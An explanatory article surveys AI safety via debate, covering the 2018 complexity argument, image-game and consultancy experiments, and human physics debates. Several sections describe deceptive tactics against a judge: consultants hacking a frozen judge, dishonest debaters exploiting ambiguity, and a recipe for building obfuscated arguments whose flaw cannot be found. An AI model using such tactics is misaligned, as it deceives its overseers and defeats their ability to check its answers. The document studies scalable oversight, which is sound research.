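# Experiments on AI safety via debate, and what they test

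## The 2018 proposal and its complexity argument

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. They supported it with an argument from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

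Since then, researchers have run debates between people, between language models, and between models trained to win. Most of these experiments differ in some way from the setting of the 2018 argument, usually for good practical reasons, and readers need some familiarity with the argument to see how.

### Supervising work that is too hard to judge

Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. A person rates the system's output, and training pushes the system towards output that people rate highly. This works as long as the person can tell good output from bad. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists cases where an unaided person probably cannot, including machine code, a large corporate network, and a new gene released into an ecosystem, whose effects appear late. A rater who cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true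 will reward both. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let supervisors give accurate feedback on systems more capable than themselves.

In debate, the AI helps supervise itself. A person may miss a subtle flaw in an answer but understand it once someone points it out. The objection may itself be wrong, so someone has to be able to answer it, and someone else has to be able to answer that reply. Irving and colleagues saw a debate between two equally able systems as the natural end of this regress. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's blog post accompanying the paper, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

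The basic game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

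The judge might be told to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. After training, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer without a debate. The debate is therefore mainly a way to produce a training signal, and experiments that stage debates without using the verdicts for training leave out that purpose.

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call the central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a liar loses to an honest opponent, and they hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, will get close to such an equilibrium, and that debaters at equilibrium will be about as capable as AI trained with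 no safety measures. If they were less capable, developers would have a reason not to use the method.

Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. In the same year, Leike and colleagues questioned whether it holds outside domains where statements are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

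### From direct judging to PSPACE

For the formal argument, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, which is the usual formal approximation of "feasible". The debaters have unlimited computing power. The difficulty of the questions H can settle then depends on what the debaters show it.

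With no help, H must work out the answer from the question q alone. The yes-or-no questions it can answer this way make up the class P.

At the next level, one debater can show H something. For example, the question might be whether a map of cities has a round trip that visits every city exactly once. Finding such a route can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a given route is quick. The answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is an x, here a route, that H accepts. Questions of this form make up NP. Irving and colleagues liken this level to ordinary reinforcement learning from human judgement, where the system may do things the person could not, provided the person can recognise success.

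Many questions cannot be settled by a single exhibit, such as whether a plan survives every possible objection. Debate therefore adds a second debater who can reply. Alice shows x to get a yes from H, and Bob answers with y to get a no. Alice can force a win exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), that is, when there is some x that H accepts whatever y Bob chooses. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂P, one level above NP. Each further statement adds one more alternation between "there exists" and "for every".

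| Statements before the verdict | Condition for a yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| n, a fixed number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP |
| a number that grows polynomially with the length of q | the same, with no fixed limit on length | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long the computation runs. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a deterministic physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as a description of its state stays small. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. Their two-line proof uses the known result that every PSPACE problem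 can be written as a formula of the form in the last row of the table, and treats a debate as that formula played as a game.

In the theorem, the theorist chooses a judge to suit the problem. In practice, the judge is a person, or a model standing in for one, and nobody can choose how that judge reasons.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

The full justification for an answer is a tree of every argument, every reply to each argument, every reply to those replies, and so on. This tree is far too large to show anyone. A debate follows only one path down it, so the complexity argument needs a reason why the judge can learn anything about the rest of the tree from that path.

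Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They can leave out Bali's beaches, the Alaskan summer and the many other considerations on the tree if each of them picks the strongest available move at every turn. Alice would have used a better objection to Bali if she had one, so the failure of the passport objection is evidence that the others fail too. For the same reason, a debater who changes her answer loses. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she has conceded that Bali beat Alaska.

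Go works in a similar way. The right opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, and an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves. But the amateur can count the score at the end of one game, which gives some evidence about which player and which opening were better.

The inference depends on how well both debaters play. If Bob plays badly and Alice wins, the judge can learn little from the transcript, because the refutation may lie on a branch Bob didn't take.

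### Counting primes

Some arguments seem too long for a short debate because they go through a great many cases one by one. Irving and colleagues show how to make such an argument fit, using the example of counting all the primes below a very large number. Counting the primes below a small number has the same structure.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to seven. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue.

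| Split | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8: four; 9–16: three | four; two | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–12: one; 13–16: two | one; one | 13–16 |
| 3 | 13–14: one; 15–16: one | one; none | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15: one; 16: none | none; none | 15 |

After four splits, Alice is committed to claiming that 15 is prime. The judge has added a few pairs of small numbers and now has to test only this one. Fifteen is three times five, so Bob wins. If Alice had hidden the extra prime elsewhere, such as in the lower half, Bob would have challenged that half instead. If she had said six and split it truthfully, every challenge by Bob would have ended at a number she was right about, so her best opening claim is the true count.

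The number of splits grows very slowly with the range. A range of about a million numbers needs twenty, and a range up to 2⁶⁴, about eighteen billion billion, needs sixty-four. The debaters do the counting so the judge doesn't have to, and their work grows much faster. Bob can pick the false half only if he knows the true count in each half, and the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite for such counts takes time that grows roughly as the square root of the range.

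*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the judge needs to check. Alice writes out the judge's own computation step by step, and Bob points to one step as faulty, so the judge checks only that step. For every problem that an efficient debate can decide, the judge then needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. This reduces the amount of checking but does not make the remaining check any easier for a person to get right.

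### What the argument needs

The theorem is about optimal play, which no trained system will reach. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to optimal are also close to honest, but concede that this hope is "far from a solid argument". They also describe a cycle that could occur in training. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither is lying, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, make the more general objection that a winning strategy can exist without any training process finding it. They treat debate as a learning problem in which the debaters do not know in advance how the judge decides, and construct cases where opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers but cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Other theorists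 have worked on strengthening the incentive to be honest. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) contains a protocol with a proof that honesty is the best policy on each individual question.

The theorem assumes a judge who is limited but never wrong. In the prime example, the outcome depends on the last check, so a judge who believes that 15 is prime gives Alice the win. Human judges have beliefs of their own, and Irving and colleagues worry that a debate could depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not, with no statements left to argue for it. They suppose that above some threshold of judge competence, the debaters' ability is practically the only limit, but they leave open whether people are above it. Lechner and colleagues give a reason to take small errors seriously by constructing problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right,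 but at least on the order of d times k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, the error rate approaches the rate of bad feedback, but in these problems it may never do so. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much damage a typical judging error would do.

Alice must also keep to her earlier claims. Suppose Bob challenges her count for the range 9–16, and she replies that she meant two primes there and five in the lower half. If the judge lets her revise, the error moves to the lower half, and a debate that follows only the path Bob challenged does not reach it. In the 2018 paper's small image experiment, a liar who could change the lie during the game did much better than one who had to declare it at the start.

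Debate also depends on Bob being able to find the flaw. Irving and colleagues want debaters of about equal strength, since a much stronger Alice may tell lies that Bob cannot refute, and they propose using one model for both sides. The theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework relied on an honest debater able to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomial effort, even against a dishonest side with no limit. Nobody has human judgement written out as a program, so in these protocols the debaters and the judge can only query it and observe the answers. Even when the debaters are equally strong, a long false argument may contain a mistake that neither can locate. Barnes and Christiano,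 in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The last condition is that debaters can choose their own side, which belongs more to the training proposal than to the theorem. In the formal game, Alice always argues for yes and Bob for no, so one of them is always wrong, and optimal play reveals which. In the proposed training game, both debaters pick their own answers and may agree. Irving and colleagues consider this a safety advantage because the rules don't require anyone to fool the judge. Assigning one debater to defend the wrong answer gives up this advantage, but they still recommended it for experiments, because people tend to be honest and the judge would have no lie to catch if both debaters told the truth. They reasoned that if the honest side beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to optimal play would adopt it. But beating the particular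 liars an experimenter recruits or prompts does not show that the honest side would beat any liar.

### An analogy, and what experiments put in its place

Irving and colleagues write that these "complexity class arguments are analogies only", and they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They infer from the analogy that supervision need not limit what debate can achieve, and that in principle only the models' capacity and training would.

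Lechner and colleagues doubt that the gap between people and advanced AI should be understood as a difference in computing power. They argue that, on standard assumptions about physical computers, no machine is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. A system that seems to do so has probably learned something about the cases that arise in practice. If they are right, the size of PSPACE matters less than the mechanism in the prime example, where an opponent narrows a dispute to a point that the judge can check. Experiments are needed to test whether that mechanism works with natural language, human judges and imperfect debaters.

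In 2018, AI systems were worse than people at most tasks, so experimenters had no superhuman debater to supervise. As a substitute, Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacks and limiting how much of it they can pass on, so that, in their words, "knows more" replaces "thinks better". The judge might see a few pixels of a picture, or a few quotations from a story. They also required that whatever the debaters reveal from the hidden material be genuine, because two people cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovers it.

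This substitute usually takes the form of a hidden-text debate, in which the debaters can read a text and the judge can see only quotations from it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used science-fiction stories, so that judges could not rely on what they already knew, and marked verified quotations for the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an engineered set-up in which hiding the story creates the capability gap and making models argue for the right answer exactly half the time creates the misalignment.

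Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that hiding a text limits the judge artificially. They expect superhuman AI to exceed people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in knowledge, and a judge cannot settle a dispute about a proof by checking quotations. The doubts of Lechner and colleagues about computing power give some support to hiding a text, because it imitates a gap in learned knowledge more closely than a gap in computing power. But the knowledge a model learns in training is not a document with passages that a judge can verify.

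Most of the later studies share a few measures. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the known correct answer. With two possible answers and assigned sides, it equals the honest debater's win rate. The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers without a debater or adviser. If debate does no better than this, it has not made the judge more accurate. Baseline accuracy is low when the questions are about a hidden text, because a judge who has not read the story is close to guessing, and much higher when the judge can see the whole problem.

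Michael and colleagues introduced a second baseline, consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The experimenter assigns the adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. They meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters cannot tell truth from falsehood and the system learns to be convincing either way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

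Because consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time, a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, however well informed the consultants are. In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, the same judge would match the consultant's accuracy, which might be 90%. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. A win for debate over consultancy shows that an opponent protects the judge from a consultant who is wrong half the time. Testing whether debate also improves on the judge's unaided answers requires a separate comparison, which some experiments omit.

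The name "debate" also causes some confusion, because "multi-agent debate" is a different technique. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes it as a process in which several models answer a question, revise their answers after reading one another's, and adopt the majority view.

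## Image games with a machine judge

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue usefully, so Irving and colleagues ran their first debates without language. The judge saw only a few pixels of a picture, chosen by the debaters. The picture represented more information than a person could take in, and each pixel represented one point in an argument.

### The MNIST experiment

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits in white on black. The judge was a small neural network. Irving and colleagues trained it to name the digit from six pixels, picked at random from the parts of the image that were not black. It was right 59.4% of the time. A second judge, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%.

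They then froze the judge, so that it learned nothing more, and had two players compete over it:

1. Both players see the full image. One has to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one.
2. Each declares its digit.
3. They take turns revealing one pixel that is not black, up to a total of six or four.
4. The judge, which sees the pixels but not the declarations, gives each digit a score. The player whose digit scores higher wins.

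In an example from Irving and colleagues, the true digit is 5 and the liar claims 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which could belong to a 6. The honest player reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank, and the judge chooses 5.

Monte Carlo tree search, rather than a trained model, chose both players' moves. For each move, it played out 10,000 possible continuations and favoured those that ended well. The search could consult the judge, so both players could look up how the judge would react to any set of pixels. The experiment therefore tests something close to optimal play, but not whether training would find such play. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed because a judge that went on learning from the true labels during the game would already have the information that debate has to supply.

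The experiment had two versions. In one, the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. The search played nine games on each image, one for every false digit, and the liar won the image if any of the nine lies succeeded. In the other version, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge on random pixels | Debate, liar free to change | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
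|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

These figures average over who moves first. Moving second helps, and the advantage is largest when the liar is free to change its answer. In that case, with four pixels, the honest player won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second.

### Why fixing the lie matters

Suppose the digit is a 4 and the liar has been steering the judge towards 9. The honest player reveals a pixel that hardly any 9 would have. A liar who has declared 9 must keep defending a digit that now looks unlikely, but one who has declared nothing can start steering towards 7 instead. If the liar doesn't have to declare a digit, the honest player must use two or three pixels to guard against nine possible errors, rather than one error per game.

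The same rule makes Alice lose when she switches from Alaska to Hawaii. As the theory predicts, it also affects how long a debate needs to be. Going from six pixels to four lowers the honest player's win rate by 14.7 percentage points when the liar can switch, but by only 3.7 when it can't.

Some of the gap between the two versions may come from the scoring. If the liar has declared 9, the judge only has to score 4 above 9, even if it scores 7 highest. If the liar hasn't declared a digit, the liar wins when the judge scores 7 highest, even by accident. The version without a fixed lie is also the closer comparison with random pixels, because in both cases the judge chooses among all ten digits. In that version, debate adds 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four, a good deal less than the headline result.

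Successful lies in the debates clustered on 8 and 9, whereas the judge's errors on random pixels had no obvious pattern. The easiest lies were calling a 5 an 8 and calling a 4 a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because players may reveal only pixels that are not black. An 8 has ink in most of the places where a 5 does, so the pixels of a 5 tend to fit an 8 too. The obvious refutation is to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules forbid it. In this game, whether a lie is harder to tell than to refute therefore depends on which pixels the refuter may reveal.

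The experiment leaves out most of what people would call a debate. Players can only reveal real pixels, so the liar can mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show. The judge doesn't follow a line of reasoning or weigh replies. It would give the same verdict if all six pixels arrived at once, and it classifies them as if they were a random sample, although two opponents picked them. Random pixels are also a weak comparison, because a single helpful player would presumably beat them too. The gain over them therefore doesn't show that the judge needs an opponent.

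### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues also built a website for a game between people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge sees a blank background on which the debaters can draw rectangles. The debaters can say anything, including lies, but each can reveal only one pixel per game, and that pixel is always genuine.

If Alice states the colour of a pixel and Bob knows that she is lying, he can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect accepted her statement, so most true statements never need checking. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is defending "dog", says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a pixel that Bob can no longer explain, and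 Alice reveals it.

This is much closer to the argument about counting primes, but the evidence is thin. Irving and colleagues played the game informally at OpenAI and found that the honest side tended to win, but they published no win rates and left formal experiments for later. They also usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a consistent false picture is hard. Part of the honest side's advantage may therefore be that people are slow at lying, and a capable AI system might not be. A pixel also shows only what colour a spot is, so when the debaters agree on the colours but disagree about whether the spot is an eye, the judge needs some knowledge of cats to decide.

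### Adding a consultant

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, adds the comparison that the MNIST experiment lacked. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. The images came from MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photos of animals and vehicles). The researchers used each dataset in its original form and in a "whitened" version, which they processed so that a simple linear classifier could do no better than chance.

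In their consultancy, one player names a class and reveals the four cells that best support it. The player can name any class, so this is open consultancy, but it aims only for a high score from the judge, whether or not the class is correct. In their debates, the first player names a class and an opponent picks two of the four cells. The researchers tried three scoring rules, none of which requires a player to defend a wrong answer. Under one, the opponent only tries to lower the judge's score for the named class. This is a proposer-critic debate, in which one side gives an answer and the other attacks it. Under the other two, the opponent also names a class, which may be the same as the first player's.

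The researchers' main measure is selection accuracy, the share of images on which the first player names the true class. They prefer it to judge accuracy because it measures the answer a trained system would give. On the original MNIST, choosing the cells well could raise their judge's accuracy from 60.6% with four random cells to 99.2% with the four most helpful ones, as high as that of a network that saw the whole image.

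To vary the players' strength, they borrowed an idea from Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a set of actions that someone trusts, such as those a person might take, with a probability for each. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it follows the original probabilities, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the expected harm can't exceed 1/q times its original level, or ten times when q is one tenth.

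Here the trusted source is a random choice of cells. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36. The consultant ranks them all by how confident they make the judge, and reveals one set at random from the top k. At k = 1 it always reveals the top-ranked set, and at k = 58,905 it picks at random from all of them. Debaters do the same at each of their moves. The first player always names the class that would score best on average given how the players will choose cells, so the class is never random.

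At the weakest setting, the answer is the class that the weak judge favours on average over every possible set of four cells from the image. This works remarkably well, even though nobody selects any evidence.

### Frozen and trained judges

In the first set of experiments, the judge learned from random cells and was then frozen, as in 2018. The table gives the judge's own accuracy on one random set of cells, followed by selection accuracy for the averaged judge and for players at full strength. The debaters took turns, one cell at a time, and the opponent acted only as a critic.

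| Images | One random set | Average over all sets | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

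On all six sets of images, the consultant's answers got worse as it got better at choosing cells. A strong consultant finds the rare combinations of cells on which the judge is confident but wrong. This is judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. Reinforcement learning against a frozen language-model judge can also reward it. Adding an opponent largely prevented judge hacking. Debate's accuracy stayed close to the averaged judge's at every strength, and at full strength it beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

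But debate hardly improved on the averaged judge. With two equally strong players at their best setting, debate was ahead by 2.9 points on whitened FashionMNIST, 1.9 on MNIST and less than one point on the other four datasets. At full strength, it was behind on three of the six. Debate did even worse on judge accuracy, where consultancy was ahead on four of the six when each method ran at its best strength. An opponent who picks half the cells to mislead the judge leaves it with less useful evidence.

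The researchers then trained the judge during the game. At each step the players chose cells against the current judge, and the judge learned from the true label. Irving and colleagues had ruled this out because it uses the true labels, which debate is meant to find, and the 2026 researchers agree that it isn't a realistic method of supervision. They did it to make the judge more like the one in the PSPACE theorem, which is limited only by computing power.

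Debate lost its lead over consultancy when the judges were trained. When the judge could also see the named class, consultancy scored 94.4% on MNIST and the best debate scored 94.1%. On whitened FashionMNIST, the best debate scored 76.2% and consultancy 75.5%. These judges had learned mostly to believe the first player, but they still penalised claims that the cells contradicted, which kept the player's answers fairly accurate.

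### What the opponent contributes

The researchers conclude that the opponent helps mainly by keeping the first player away from the rare sets of cells that fool the judge, and that the complexity mechanism contributes little. This fits their results well, since debate helps only when the judge is exploitable, and averaging, which involves no opponent, helps nearly as much. If debate helped because the players alternate moves, a trained judge should have been able to use that alternation, for instance by learning to trust a class only if two cells support it whatever two cells the opponent adds.

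However, when the judge couldn't see the named class, it did better if it knew which player had revealed each cell. In debates of four single-cell turns on MNIST, its accuracy was 85.2% with that knowledge and 73.7% when the researchers shuffled the player labels. They caution that the judge may have used these labels only to work out what the first player was claiming.

The comparison with trained judges may also favour consultancy. Each method could try 1,296 combinations of cells per image, but the consultant chose freely among all of them, while in the two-turn debates the first player chose among 36 pairs and the opponent among 36 replies to each. In a follow-up on whitened FashionMNIST, a consultant with 324 combinations to choose from scored 73.6% and one with 1,296 scored 76.6%, so having more options helped. On CIFAR-10, where the researchers limited both methods to 144 combinations,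 the two-turn debate scored about one point higher, a difference they estimate is not statistically significant.

The larger limitation is the task. Averaging over random cells works because a random piece of a shirt usually looks like a piece of a shirt. The researchers point out that random lines from a book would seldom answer a question about it, so averaging would be a much poorer substitute for an opponent there. An image game also makes little use of the complexity mechanism. The judge could easily classify the picture if it saw all of it, so it lacks evidence rather than computing power. A judge with unlimited computing power could work out the best arguments from the evidence itself, and the researchers suspect that debate helps most when the judge can't.

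One experiment added a minimal form of argument by letting the players attach one bit, a 0 or a 1, to each cell they revealed. The bits had no fixed meaning, so the players had to develop any use for them during training. They mostly used the bits to repeat the first player's claim, which the judge could already see, and accuracy barely changed.

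## Obfuscated arguments and the revised protocols

Players in an image game can only uncover pixels, so they have little room to argue. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate in words to test whether the honest side wins when the judge does not understand the subject. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes these debates, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes the later ones. The team kept finding ways for a dishonest debater to win, and changed the rules to try to stop them. It found no rule that stopped the last one, the obfuscated argument, and several theorists have since designed protocols to deal with it.

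### Debates about physics

Barnes and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist and paying them based on how good their answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and wrong answers. They wanted rules that would lead the layperson to pay for correct answers instead. Two debaters who understood the question well stood in for highly capable AI systems. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one.

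The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful use of concepts but little calculation. One asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team had also tried hidden-text debates, but preferred physics because its concepts confuse the judge even when nobody hides anything. They left out formal mathematics, where they were fairly confident that debate would work. They also had trouble with a question about slinky springs, because videos showed what the spring does but none of the debaters could explain why.

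At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It would then compare the workers' verdicts with direct answers and with the answers of judges who had read a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, so the team switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters. These judges spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

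The team then replaced the statistical comparison with a target that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. In theory the honest side has a systematic advantage, so they thought it should win nearly always under a working set of rules. This is a much stricter standard than beating a baseline. However, the two write-ups give examples instead of win rates, and the players were mostly team members and contractors. The write-ups are good evidence that certain dishonest tactics exist, but weak evidence about how often those tactics would succeed.

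### How the dishonest side won

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could avoid the weak point in their argument. For example, when an honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice had frozen unevenly, the opponent claimed not to understand the question and asked a different one. The judge struggled to track which objections still needed an answer. A dishonest debater could also divide the problem misleadingly and then make only true claims about the parts.

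The team therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, each making an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters. They then object to each other's claims, and a debater may concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a dispute over the number of primes up to 20, which the debaters narrow down much as Alice and Bob did above. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

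Later versions added further rules, which Barnes and Christiano list with the problem that prompted each.

| Problem | Rule change |
|---|---|
| The claims are true but suggest a false conclusion | The debaters may dispute which answer the round's claims support |
| Nobody can say whether a vague claim is true | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| A debater returns to the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the score |
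| A debater overstates its confidence | The score depends on the accuracy of the stated probabilities |
| Either of two claims may be false, but at least one must be | Each probability takes the opponent's earlier claims as given |

The overconfidence rule addresses a flaw in judging debaters only by how often they win. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater looks slightly better whenever the claim turns out true, which is 98% of the time. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to exaggerate.

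The team also changed how it chose judges, because workers from Positly, another recruitment site, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. It began to accept only people who answered all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges were careful but still found the physics hard.

### Cross-examination

Dividing a debate into rounds made ambiguity more of a problem. In a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but water doesn't have to spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited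 the step under attack. This was hard to explain in 250 characters, and judges did not reliably follow the explanation.

The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent taken at the moment when the opponent wrote the disputed words. The copy does not know which step the debate later examined, so it cannot choose the meaning that best defends that step. If the copies answer consistently, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If they contradict each other, the honest debater quotes the contradiction to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

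Human debaters can't be copied as language models can, so Barnes and colleagues used an approximation that depends on good faith. If an opponent's answer surprises the questioner, the players go back to the disputed words, settle what they mean and replay the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues also proposed teams of two, in which a partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers in place of a copy.

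In the complexity analogy, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time. It does this by letting debaters argue about calculations whose intermediate states are too long to quote to the judge. The honest debater can ask copies of the opponent about single bits of such a state, as though the opponent had written the whole state down at the start.

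Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several practical examples, but they also saw a difficulty for training. A debater who wants to stay vague has to be predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. They think this game has no equilibrium, whereas the hope in 2018 was that debaters would be honest at equilibrium.

### Errors that neither side can find

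Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. On the dishonest side, she used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. On the honest side, she was fairly sure that this was wrong, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could not find the faulty step, even though the honest side knew everything the dishonest side knew.

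An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither debater can locate. Suppose such an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and one is wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. An honest debater who challenges one step at random has a 1% chance of exposing the error. Otherwise, the judge examines a correct step and the dishonest debater wins. To have a 90% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 90 steps, so the debate would save almost no work.

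If a 100-step argument can fail only when at least ten steps are wrong, checking 20 random steps of a failed argument finds an error about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument checked this way if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

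A judge cannot distrust every long argument, because honest ones can look the same as obfuscated ones. Suppose an honest argument has 100 correct steps, and a dishonest opponent claims that it contains an error but cannot say where. Finding that a step is correct is little evidence that they all are, because 99 of the 100 steps in an obfuscated argument are also correct. Even if the judge is 99% sure of each step and treats the steps as independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is only about 37%. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in the smallest claims to side with the honest debater. They think requiring that much confidence is probably unreasonable.

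Barnes and Christiano also explain how to construct obfuscated arguments on purpose. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks any unrelated claim A that is as likely to be true as false, then argues that (1) A is true and (2) A implies F. Exactly one of these is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, so a debater who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which. Each can be defended in the same way with a new unrelated claim, which gives four claims, one of them wrong. Seven rounds of splitting produce 128 claims, still with only one error.

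In ordinary language, the liar repeatedly picks a subclaim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true if the liar's answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied, and that these looked no different from honest ones. But when a reader asked in the comments on their post whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The liar's advantage was also less clear in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater has plenty of other tactics.

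### The condition that fails

The PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues applies only to optimal play, and the optimal reply to an obfuscated argument is to identify the faulty step. A debater with limited computing power may be unable to do this, even if it is as strong as its opponent. The judge then loses the main reason for trusting a single line of argument, because the debater's failure to produce a good objection no longer shows that none exists.

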